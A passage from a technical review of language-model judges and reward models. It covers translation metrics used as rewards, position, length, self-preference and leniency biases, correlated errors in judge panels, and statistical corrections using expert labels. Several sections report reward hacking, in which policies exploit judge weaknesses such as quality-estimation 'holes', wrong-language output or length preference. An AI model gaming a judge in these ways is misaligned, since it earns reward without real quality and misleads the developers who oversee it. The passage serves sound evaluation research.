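XCOMET didn't have the earlier ratings of the same texts, so the comparison mostly shows how much those ratings help. They work much like the expert reference answers in *No Free Labels*, except that they show the judge errors rather than a correct answer.

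Specialist AutoMQM needs earlier human ratings of the same source text in its prompt, so on a new text it falls back to ordinary prompting. To use it as a reward, a developer would need rated translations of every training text. Five rated translations for each of 10,000 texts would require 50,000 human ratings. The ratings would also become less useful as the policy stopped making the errors they describe. These limits make Specialist AutoMQM a poor fit for a long training run on fresh text, though it suits a fixed benchmark well.

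### Translation metrics as rewards

Dedicated metrics can also be exploited, even before any training. Many translation systems generate several candidates and submit the one that a metric scores highest, which tends to be one that the metric overrates. In the invented group of four translations above, this method would choose translation 3, which scored 89 but was worth 80.

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking may favour systems that choose their output in this way, and says that the official ranking, based on human ratings, will replace it. Some entrants also used GEMBA-ESA, a prompted judge, as a reward model, so the concern extends beyond dedicated metrics.

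Reinforcement learning can exploit a metric's errors more than selection can, because the policy can learn to produce whatever the metric overrates. *Mending the Holes* (2026), a study of reward hacking in multilingual translation, used reference-free quality-estimation models as the reward. These models score a translation against the source text alone, which makes them attractive for languages with few professional translations. They also have "holes", where a bad translation gets a good score. Training amplified these errors and made the policy's translations worse.

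The remedy, called WALAR, kept the quality-estimation model and added two checks to the reward. One matches words in the source with words in the translation to detect content the policy left out or made up. The other checks whether the translation is in the requested language. A model trained this way to translate among 101 languages beat LLaMAX, a strong open multilingual model, by a large margin across 1,400 translation directions.

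The language check points to a weakness in learned metrics. A person would never give a high mark to a translation in the wrong language, but a metric trained only on ratings of real attempts may have seen few such cases. Lavie and colleagues found related weaknesses in the evaluators at WMT25, using test cases built to expose them. Evaluators could give good scores to fluent text unrelated to the source, and their scores often matched human judgment poorly in languages with little training data. A policy that explores widely enough will find some of these cases on its own.

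*GRRM* (2026) found a similar problem with BLEURT, a trained metric that compares a translation with a reference. One system scored high on BLEURT but dropped when a reasoning language model judged the same translations. The drop shows that a high BLEURT score can depend on qualities that don't earn a high score from another capable evaluator, but it doesn't by itself prove that the reasoning judge was right.

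*GRRM* proposes a reward model that reads all of a group's translations together and ranks them, instead of scoring each one separately. This suits GRPO, which compares translations within a group, and resembles how WMT's raters worked in 2026, when they saw three translations side by side. Reading translations together can help an evaluator notice a small difference in meaning, but it doesn't help if they all share an error that the evaluator can't recognise.

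## Biases that judges have and share

Some of a judge's repeated errors are biases, meaning that a feature other than quality, such as an answer's position or length, regularly shifts its verdict. The basic test is to change that feature, keep quality the same, and see whether the verdict changes.

### Order of presentation

Position bias is the easiest to measure, because a tester only has to swap two answers and ask again. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 general judges this way on pairs of answers from MT-Bench. It measured bias as the distance between the first answer's share of wins and one half, so 0 means no preference and 0.5 means the same position always wins. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.125 and Qwen 3 8B 0.192.

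Asking a judge the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the most stable verdicts in the study, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest position bias.

A good result on one task may not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.041 on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that the same model had a very strong bias towards the second option when comparing summaries. It picked the second summary in both orders 794 times, and the first in both orders only once. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 68 and 38.

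The usual remedy for position bias, which Zheng and colleagues used on MT-Bench, is to judge each pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. This doubles the number of judge calls and yields no preference on pairs where the verdicts conflict.

Scoring answers one at a time avoids pairwise comparison, but the order of the prompt can still affect the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rubrics in a fixed order with a balanced mix of orders. For GPT-OSS-120B, the top-ranked answer changed in 21 to 38 percent of cases, although this judge had the lowest average bias in the study. The order must therefore have affected some answers more than others, and GRPO doesn't cancel errors that differ between answers. Shuffling the rubric at random stops one order from always favouring the same answers, but it makes the scores noisy.

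### Length

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in the 21 judges they tested, though they warn that the result comes from a single pairwise prompt. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. This correlation can't separate the effect of length from that of quality, so it could miss a judge's preference for long answers if the longer answers in the test happened to be worse.

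*Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from content by lengthening 50 answers without adding any facts. Three judges scored between +0.24 and +0.44, where a positive score means a preference for the longer version, while Claude scored −0.12. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses a stricter test that pads an answer with repeated sentences. The padding makes the answer strictly worse, so any preference for the padded version is a mistake.

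In medicine, longer answers can rank much higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places, after adjusting for which model wrote it and where it appeared in the list. Longer answers may have deserved some of that gain, since completeness was one of the five grading criteria.

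Length bias can also favour short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five trained reward models on maths problems, and four were less accurate when the correct answer was the longer one. One model's accuracy fell from 81.2 to 56.2 percent.

Developers commonly adjust scores statistically for length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimates how scores rise with length, then lowers the scores of answers longer than the median and raises those of shorter ones. Answers with a safety-critical error stay at zero. The adjustment removes the average effect of length, but it also penalises an answer that is long because the case is complicated.

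### Formatting and tone

Headings, bullet points and a confident tone don't change what an answer claims, but presentation can strongly influence judges. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, for example, plausible explanations misled the judges.

Text unrelated to the quality of the answers can affect a judge's verdict. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) added such text to the prompt, including a claim that 90 percent of people preferred a particular answer and a description of an assistant's volunteer work at an animal shelter. Qwen 3 4B, judging without reasoning first, kept the same verdict 87 percent of the time after the claim and 89 percent after the description. Some of the changes were probably random, because the judge's settings allowed its output to vary between runs.

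A developer can remove formatting before grading and write criteria that refer only to content. Tone is harder to remove because it is part of the wording, and rewriting an answer in a neutral tone could change its meaning.

### Preference for a model's own answers

Judges often favour their own answers, but this bias is hard to measure because those answers may be better. To account for this, Ansari and colleagues compare the rank a judge gives its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges give it. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher, out of a possible seven, even though the answers were anonymous.

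| Judge | Average rank of its answers (1 is best) | Places gained from its own judging | Competitors it ranked below itself (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | 93.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | 89.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 | 56.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 | 30.2 |
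| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 18.8 |

The last column would be misleading by itself, because Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers below most of the others but still higher than the other judges ranked them. The number of places gained can also mislead. The other judges already ranked Claude Opus 5 around second on average, so it could gain only about one place. Its gain of 0.97 is therefore not evidence that it is less biased than the GPT models.

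Judges showed this preference even when the authors' names were hidden, and revealing the names reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the rubric also made little difference. Ansari and colleagues suggest that judges respond to a familiar style or kind of evidence, though they didn't measure this. They also had no completed physician review, so they couldn't determine whether an answer's author or the other judges ranked it more accurately.

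In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used tasks that a program could check to compare how often judges passed their own failed outputs with how often they passed those of unrelated models. On coding tests, GPT-5's rate was 20 times higher for its own failures. On simple instructions such as "no commas", most judges' rates were only slightly higher for their own failures, and the difference was statistically significant for just two judges.

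Repeated errors could explain the coding result even if judges don't favour programs for being their own. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program may misunderstand it again when grading, as the judges in *No Free Labels* seemed to do, and hiding the author's name can't prevent that.

Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference could shift HealthBench scores by up to 10 points. It affected criteria about communication and emergency referrals more than criteria about accuracy. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference on the simple instructions but didn't eliminate it.

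In GRPO, one policy generates every answer in a group, so a judge's preference for answers from that policy largely cancels out. A preference for a familiar style still affects the relative rewards if some of the answers are closer to that style than others.

### Leniency

A lenient judge accepts too many bad answers. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested 14 judges on feedback that language models had written for students' faulty Python programs. Most judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. (The judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.)

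Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the failure to reject most invalid feedback, because only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid. At those rates, a judge given 1,000 items would accept 888 of the 925 valid ones and reject only 19 of the 75 invalid ones. It would be right 90.7 percent of the time, while one that accepted everything would be right 92.5 percent.

Majority voting doesn't help much when most of the judges are lenient. In this study, it caught 19.2 percent of the invalid feedback. When Jain and colleagues instead let any four of the 14 judges veto an item, the panel caught 30.9 percent, still less than a third, and accepted 95.5 percent of the valid feedback.

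One study used human labels to estimate each judge's error rates and correct for them. This brought the estimated share of valid feedback from each model within 1.2 percentage points of the true share. But the correction applies only to the overall share and doesn't identify which pieces of feedback are invalid, so it can't fix the reward for an individual answer.

### Criteria that shift between comparisons

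A judge may prefer answer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is more complete, and C to A because C is shorter. Each choice is defensible, but together they don't produce a ranking.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, looked for such contradictions using 650 questions with six answers each. Thirteen judges compared every pair of answers in both orders. The researchers measured the share of pairs where the two orders gave conflicting results, and the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking.

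When the six answers came from models of very different ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself on 7 percent of pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 14 percent. When one model wrote all six, as in a GRPO group, the figures rose to 25 and 44 percent. The paper's abstract says both models were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but its results support this only for Gemini.

Feng and colleagues tested whether shifting criteria were responsible by having the judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair. Conflicts between the two orders fell by 16.1 percent, and the number of verdicts that would have to change fell by 11.0 percent. The fixed rubric evidently helped, but most of the inconsistency remained. Position bias and randomness also affect both measures, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the original inconsistency came from shifting criteria.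 And if the rubric is wrong, the judge applies the wrong standard more consistently.

Rubric rewards fix the criteria for each question, but the judge can still interpret a vague criterion such as "appropriate detail" differently from one answer to the next.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Jayarao and colleagues compared three small Qwen 3 models with and without reasoning on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, reasoning raised average accuracy by about 10.5 points and used 1.8 times as much computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by only 4.5 points and used about eight times as much computation.

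Reasoning helped most on difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 60 to 79 percent, and on reasoning tasks, where it rose from 77 to 96 percent. On safety, a detailed rubric without reasoning did better (95 percent) than reasoning without a rubric (88 percent). The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50 percent on difficult chat and safety even when it reasoned.

The 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts were also more stable when the researchers introduced possible sources of bias.

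| Change to the prompt or answers | Same verdict without reasoning (%) | Same verdict with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped order | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Longer version of the worse answer | 73.9 | 83.5 |
| Claim about majority opinion | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Named source, such as "Human Expert" | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Demographic label | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Irrelevant detail | 89.2 | 93.8 |

These results come from one family of small models, but they affect how to interpret other studies. Norman and colleagues switched reasoning off in the judges that had it, so some of those judges may be less biased in normal use. But Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on simple instructions.

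### Nine judges, about two votes

Adding more judges and taking a vote is a good remedy for one judge's bias when the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how different the mistakes are, using nine judges from seven model families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people.

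Averaging n independent errors of equal size divides their variance by n. If the errors have an average correlation of r, the variance falls by a smaller factor, which is the number of effective votes:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so nine judges provided 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, effective votes. Five judges would provide 1.95. At that correlation, no number of judges could provide more than 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, effective votes.

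On 51 of the 1,000 items, all nine judges were wrong. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item, and the panel would have been right about 94 percent of the time. It was right 72.0 percent of the time, barely more than its best member at 71.8 percent. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but a developer needs labelled data to know which judge is best.

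Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel also had only 1.99 effective votes on RewardBench, where annotators' votes don't determine the right answers. Neither test involved grading long specialist answers, so the judges' errors could be more or less correlated on that task.

Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem, since the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* attributes such dependence to shared training data, architectures, prompts and failure modes, and warns that ignoring it can produce confidently wrong verdicts. In Kohli's test, asking the judges to reason step by step slightly raised the correlation (to 0.456) and lowered the panel's accuracy (to 69.2 percent).

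Extra judges can still help if they provide information the others don't. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, used labelled examples to find which judges added information and on which kinds of case. On LLMBar, a test that includes deliberately misleading answers, calling judges selectively gave 73.3 percent accuracy with about 3.5 judges per case, compared with 66.9 percent for all seven together and 68.2 percent for the best single judge. On ordinary chat comparisons, one judge was enough, while on difficult maths the full panel was the most accurate.

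### Medical questions with half the message missing

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* reports leniency, self-preference and shared errors in language-model judges. The study deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. Four models responded to the shortened conversations, and the same four judged whether each response recognised that information might be missing or was too confident.

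Two independent clinicians assessed 50 of the answers. The stricter approved 52 percent and the other 70 percent. GPT-5.5 approved 84 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 80 percent, Gemini 3.5 Flash 72 percent and Grok 4.3 66 percent. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more permissive than both clinicians.

The choice of judge also changed which models looked safe. GPT-5.5 judged 14 percent of its own answers overconfident, which ranked it second-safest. Judges from other companies put the figure at 30 percent, which ranked it third. Part of this 16-point gap reflects GPT-5.5's leniency towards every model. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* adjusts for that leniency and estimates that GPT-5.5 favours its own answers by about 10 points, though this result alone could still be due to chance. Across all four models, the preference for a company's own answers was less likely to be chance (p = 0.04).

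Agreement among the judges was a poor guide to whether they were right. They were unanimous 88 percent of the time when the remaining text was too incomplete to support a safe answer, compared with 65 percent when the question was still answerable. But their approval rate exceeded the human consensus by 27 points on the incomplete questions and by 14 on the answerable ones. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 answers in the sample that all four judges approved.

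The sample is small, and the deletions were crude. Most of the cut messages broke off mid-word, and some were administrative requests where clinical uncertainty wasn't relevant. The study's only author classified the messages and was one of the three people behind the consensus, but the comparison with the stricter clinician doesn't depend on the author's ratings.

### Why niche tasks are more exposed

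A bias does more damage when the judge can't reliably recognise quality. Suppose a legal answer should earn four points for getting the law right, and the judge adds one undeserved point for polished writing. A judge that always recognises the correct law scores a plain, correct answer three points above a polished, wrong one. A judge that recognises it only a fifth of the time gives the plain, correct answer 0.8 points on average, so the same one-point bias puts the polished, wrong answer ahead by 0.2.

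In tests by Norman and colleagues, swapping the order of the two answers changed a typical judge's verdict 9 percent of the time on MT-Bench and 17 percent of the time on the harder JudgeBench. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest judges on both benchmarks, changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. JudgeBench questions have objectively correct answers, so a judge that can work them out doesn't need to rely on position as much.

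These tests compare hard questions with easier ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing niche subjects with familiar ones. Ansari and colleagues compared 30 medical specialties and found no clear difference in self-preference. It ranged from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, a spread that chance could explain. That counts against the idea that every bias grows with specialisation, but the study didn't measure the judges' knowledge of each specialty. It also measured the size of the bias rather than how often it led to a wrong verdict. In the legal example, the polished answer wins only because the judge's legal knowledge is weaker, so testing for bias on everyday chat could miss the problem.

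## Measuring a judge's errors with a small expert sample

The direct way to check whether a judge is precise enough is to have experts label some answers from the task and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. Expert labels are expensive, so the method has to work with a few hundred at most. How much such a sample reveals depends first on how common failures are.

### When failures are rare

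Suppose 0.1 percent of a product's answers contain a serious failure, and a judge flags 95 percent of the failures and 1 percent of the sound answers. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are failures, and the judge flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 sound answers. Only 95 of its 1,094 flags are correct, a precision of about 9 percent.

If 5 percent of the answers were failures, the same judge would have a flag precision of 83 percent. A test set with many planted failures can therefore make a judge look far more useful than it will be on ordinary answers.

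Experts learn more here by checking the answers that the judge flags, which measures flag precision directly, and by planting failures to see how many it catches. Labelling a random sample helps little because experts who read 200 answers would probably not see a single failure. The sample is also too small to check the judge's false-positive rate. For half of its flags to be right, the judge would have to flag fewer than one sound answer in 1,000, but even if it flagged none of 200 sound answers, its true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent.

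MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for teachers and pupils, used both methods after false alarms overwhelmed its analysts. Its evaluators are general judges, each with a rubric for one kind of failure, such as unsafe advice, undeserved praise or a response that breaks off. Over six months they flagged about 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model confirmed only 6 percent of those failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes three changes the company made to 21 evaluators.

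First, many of the evaluators now run the same judge three to five times and raise a flag only if every run fails the answer. The runs stop as soon as one passes the answer, so most answers need only one call. Second, the team chose a judge model for each evaluator separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on many questions of tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 did best on checks of structure and maths. Third, it softened most of the rubrics so that only clear, serious failures count. The old rubric for undeserved praise failed any response with three strong phrases of praise close together, including feedback that praised specific work and then corrected it. Under the new rubric, the number of such phrases isn't enough on its own to fail a response.

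The team compared the old and new evaluators on 2,482 invented cases, and on 570 more that each contained an unmistakable failure.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 | 43 |
| Flags that were wrong | 3,978 | 45 |
| Flag precision (%) | 0.6 | 48.9 |
| Planted severe failures caught, by evaluator (%) | 73–100 | 100 |

False flags fell by 99 percent, and the evaluators caught every planted failure. However, 30 of the 43 correct flags concerned malformed or cut-off responses, which anyone can recognise. The other 19 evaluators raised 58 flags in total, of which 13 (22 percent) were correct. That is still a large improvement, but much smaller than the overall figure suggests.

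Rohlfs and colleagues also tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases they used to measure them. They checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but the new ones entirely by hand. Some evaluators were tested on only 12 planted failures, and catching all 12 is compatible with a true catch rate of 74 percent. The team didn't test the three changes separately, so nobody knows which mattered most.

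These settings work for choosing cases for analysts to read, but they would make a poor reward. The new evaluators are designed to pass borderline failures, so those answers would receive full reward in training. The median evaluator also flags only 0.04 percent of cases, so the answers in nearly every GRPO group would all receive the same reward, which gives the policy no training signal.

### Correcting a measured pass rate

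When failures are common, a small expert sample can correct the pass rate that a judge reports for a much larger set of answers. The correction uses the judge's true-positive rate, also called sensitivity, and its true-negative rate, also called specificity. The judge's pass rate combines the right answers it accepts with the wrong answers it accepts:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

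Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judges.

Suppose a judge passes 70 percent of answers and has a sensitivity of 0.9. If its specificity is 0.6, the true pass rate is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60 percent. If its specificity is 0.4, the true pass rate is 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or 33 percent. A developer who measured a specificity of 0.6 on general questions and applied it to a specialised task where it was actually 0.4 would report nearly twice the true rate.

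A less precise judge also needs more expert labels. If experts label 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and the judge alone grades a very large set, the 60 percent estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points. The 33 percent estimate has a margin of about 22 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 11 to 55 percent.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels narrow the whole interval to less than 10 points. The corrected pass rate there is zero, so the interval can extend in only one direction, and most developers would need more labels to get the same width. Lee and colleagues also show how to use labels more efficiently. A developer starts with about ten right and ten wrong answers, estimates whether the judge's errors on right answers or on wrong answers add more uncertainty, and has experts label more answers of that kind.

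*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much a judge's error rates vary by subject. Two small models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many academic subjects. A judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right choice. The answer key served as the ground truth.

The table shows Mistral Large's error rates when judging answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large passed 70 percent of Qwen's law answers, but only 31 percent were right. The last column applies each subject's error rates to that 70 percent.

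| Error rates measured on | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected pass rate in law (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.95 | 0.57 | 52 |
| Biology | 0.99 | 0.40 | 24 |
| Engineering | 0.65 | 0.80 | 111 |
| Law | 0.84 | 0.34 | 22 |

Correcting the law estimate with error rates from maths leaves it far too high, and using those from engineering gives an impossible result. Even the judge's own error rates in law give only a rough estimate, with an interval from 0 to 50 percent. In law the denominator of the formula is 0.18, so the correction multiplies any error in the numerator by more than five.

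Some of the judge's errors are debatable, because a model can choose the right option for bad reasons. That could justify rejecting a right answer, but hardly justifies accepting reasoning that led to a wrong one. In law, the judge accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

### When two models share one set of error rates

Developers comparing two models can halve the cost of labelling by measuring the judge's errors on one model's answers and using the same figures for both. Fiedler shows that this can reverse the models' ranking.

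In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, however, Gemma 3's pass rate was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's. Correcting both pass rates with error rates measured on Qwen's answers widened that gap to 33 points. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the corrected gap was 22 points, again in Qwen's favour. The intervals for both corrected gaps excluded zero, so a developer would have had good reason to trust the wrong result.

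When a judge has the same error rates on two models' answers, the correction divides the raw difference between the models by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), known as Youden's J. For Mistral Large on Qwen's biology answers, J was 0.38, so the correction turns a raw difference of −12.7 into about −33. But this judge accepted 99 percent of Qwen's right answers and only 75 percent of Gemma's. The raw difference came from the judge's unequal error rates on the two models, and the correction magnified it.

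Measuring the errors separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better. Another method, PPI++, did better by starting from the experts' own labels for each model and using the judge's verdicts only to refine them, with less weight if the judge is poor. Its estimate had Gemma ahead by about 14 or 15 points, depending on the judge, which is the right direction but three times the true gap.

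Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. In biology, the problem was clear from these figures, since Mistral Large's J on Gemma's answers was only 0.09. But in maths, where the two models were almost equally accurate, J was moderate for both and the difference could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 6 to 9 points, with intervals that excluded zero. So when two models are close in accuracy, a good J doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will compare them correctly.

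The same problem can arise within a single training run. Error rates measured on the policy's early answers may not hold later, because training changes how the policy writes.

### Comparing the judge with each expert

The correction treats the experts' labels as the truth, but experts often disagree. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of whether the judge represents the group of experts about as well as one of its members does. The test doesn't require choosing one true label for each item, but it needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items.

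Suppose three specialists and a judge each mark the same 100 answers as acceptable or not. For each answer, the developer checks whether the judge or one of the specialists, A, agrees better with the other two specialists. The judge and A tie on 65 answers, the judge does better on 15, and A does better on 20. Ties count for both, so the judge does at least as well as A on 80 percent of the answers, and A does at least as well as the judge on 85 percent.

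Since a judge is much cheaper than a specialist, the test allows it to be slightly worse. Calderon and colleagues subtract 0.2 from the human's score for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. A paired t-test then checks whether the judge's 0.80 is significantly higher than 0.85 − 0.2, or 0.65. It is (p ≈ 0.007), so the judge wins against A. The developer repeats the comparison, leaving out each of the other specialists in turn, and adjusts the results for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the specialists.

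The result depends heavily on the margin. With the crowd workers' margin of 0.1, the same judge would not win against A (p is about 0.2). The test is most lenient when the humans are experts, because their time costs the most. That leniency makes sense for deciding whether to pay for more labels, but a developer who wants a reward for medical advice may need a stricter margin.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, all now outdated, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on criteria about colour, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. The test is also hard to pass when the experts disagree a lot, because it is then hard to tell whether the judge or the left-out expert fits the group better.

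In many datasets, the same people don't label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for these cases. The test repeatedly draws a sample of items with, for example, three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the judge's label, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, the judge passes if the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10 percent. If the humans' agreement is 0.60 on a scale like kappa's, their disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so agreement may fall to 0.56.

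Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt and in 95 when each used the best of several prompts, though choosing the best prompt may inflate the second figure. About 100 items were often sufficient, and a specialist team could label that many in a few days. The failures show that a developer can't assume a capable model will match human annotators on a new task.

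### Keeping weaker judges

A developer with several judges might use expert labels to find the most accurate ones and drop the rest. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues for keeping nearly all of them and using the labels to learn how much weight each deserves. When there are two options, a judge that is right 30 percent of the time is as informative as one that is right 70 percent of the time, because the developer can reverse its verdicts. One way to weight a vote is

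weight = log(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

This gives +0.85 at 70 percent accuracy, 0 at 50 percent and −0.85 at 30 percent. Weak judges can also help by disagreeing with the others, which marks a case as uncertain. After combining the votes into a probability, Li's method adjusts it with a curve fitted to the labelled examples, so that cases given a probability of 80 percent turn out right about 80 percent of the time.

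Li compared full panels with smaller selections on four benchmarks, using log loss, a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. On RewardBench 2, log loss was 0.006 for all 174 evaluators together and 0.013 for the five most accurate. On RewardBench, the full panel reached a log loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the top five needed more than 300.

The advantage depends on the final adjustment. Without it, the three best judges on JudgeBench chose correctly 80.3 percent of the time, and the full panel of 38 only 73.9 percent. Li also recommends dropping judges whose output is often unreadable, and says the adjustment needs at least about 30 labels.

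The reported losses are hard to reconcile with those accuracies. Every wrong choice adds at least 0.69 to the total before averaging, so the full panel's log loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench would mean it was wrong on at most 2.3 percent of pairs. Before the adjustment it was wrong on 26 percent, and an adjustment that mainly rescales probabilities shouldn't correct that many choices. One possible explanation is that the right answer had the same label in most pairs, which the fitted curve could learn without information from the judges. The argument for keeping weak judges is sound in principle, but these results are poor evidence of how much keeping them helps. The argument also assumes that the judges' errors are independent, and those of Kohli's nine judges were not.

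### Labels that the developer has already used

Once a developer has rewritten a prompt to fit a set of expert labels, agreement on those labels no longer shows how well the judge will do on new answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) tuned a judge of code quality on 15 directories. The judge's scores exactly matched the reference scores on 80 percent of those directories, but with the same prompt they matched on 51.9 percent of the full set of 54.

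The full set of 54 directories includes the 15 used for tuning, so the drop on new material is even larger. The judge matched 28 of the 54 and 12 of the 15, so it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41 percent.

Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Senior engineers scored the original 15, but a model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39, so some of it could come from the change in labels. The 80 percent figure from the tuning set was also not strong evidence, because 12 matches out of 15 gives a 95 percent interval of 52 to 96 percent.

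The usual safeguard is to set some expert labels aside while revising the prompt, then test the judge on them once at the end. With 200 labels, a developer might use 80 for revisions and keep 120 for the final test.

### Screening a reward for noise

A judge that supplies rewards also has to give consistent scores, which a developer can check without expert labels. In *Thomson*, a report on Thomson Reuters's models for legal, tax and news work, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe a test that compares two kinds of variation. They collect several answers to each of a fixed set of questions and have the judge score every answer several times.

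Differences between repeated scores of the same answer are noise. Differences between answers to the same question contain both noise and any real preference the judge has. Training scores each answer only once, so the team calculates how much single scores vary within a group and then removes the noise:

(signal-to-noise ratio)² = (variance between answers, scored once each ÷ variance between repeated scores of one answer) − 1

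If repeated scores have a variance of 0.01 and single scores within a group have a variance of 0.05, the squared ratio is 4 and the ratio is 2, so the judge's preferences are twice as large as its noise. If both variances are 0.01, the ratio is 0 and all the apparent differences between answers are noise, but GRPO would still turn them into advantages.

Chen and colleagues used the ratio to reject poor combinations of judge model, prompt, reasoning effort and number of criteria per call. They found that it helped predict whether a reward would rise during training. But a rising reward means only that the policy has learned to produce answers the judge scores highly. A judge that scored purely by length would give the same answer the same score every time and have an excellent ratio, and its reward would rise as the policy wrote longer answers. Tencent's translation judges, whose scores were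 stable but often wrong, had a milder version of this problem.

For this reason, Chen and colleagues use the ratio only as a first filter and still rely on experts to validate a reward. Unlike expert review, the filter is practical to repeat after every change to a prompt. They call a judge well calibrated if differences in its scores match the differences in quality that experts see. To measure this for GRPO, experts have to compare several of the policy's answers to the same question.

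## How training exploits a judge's errors

When experts check a judge, they test it only on the answers they read. Training then changes the model's answers in whatever way raises the scores the judge gives. An error in the judge's scoring that hardly matters when comparing finished models can therefore spread until it affects nearly every answer.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide a judge's score into three parts:

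judge's score = true reward + bias + noise

Bias here means the undeserved points or deductions that come from features such as tone, and noise is random error.

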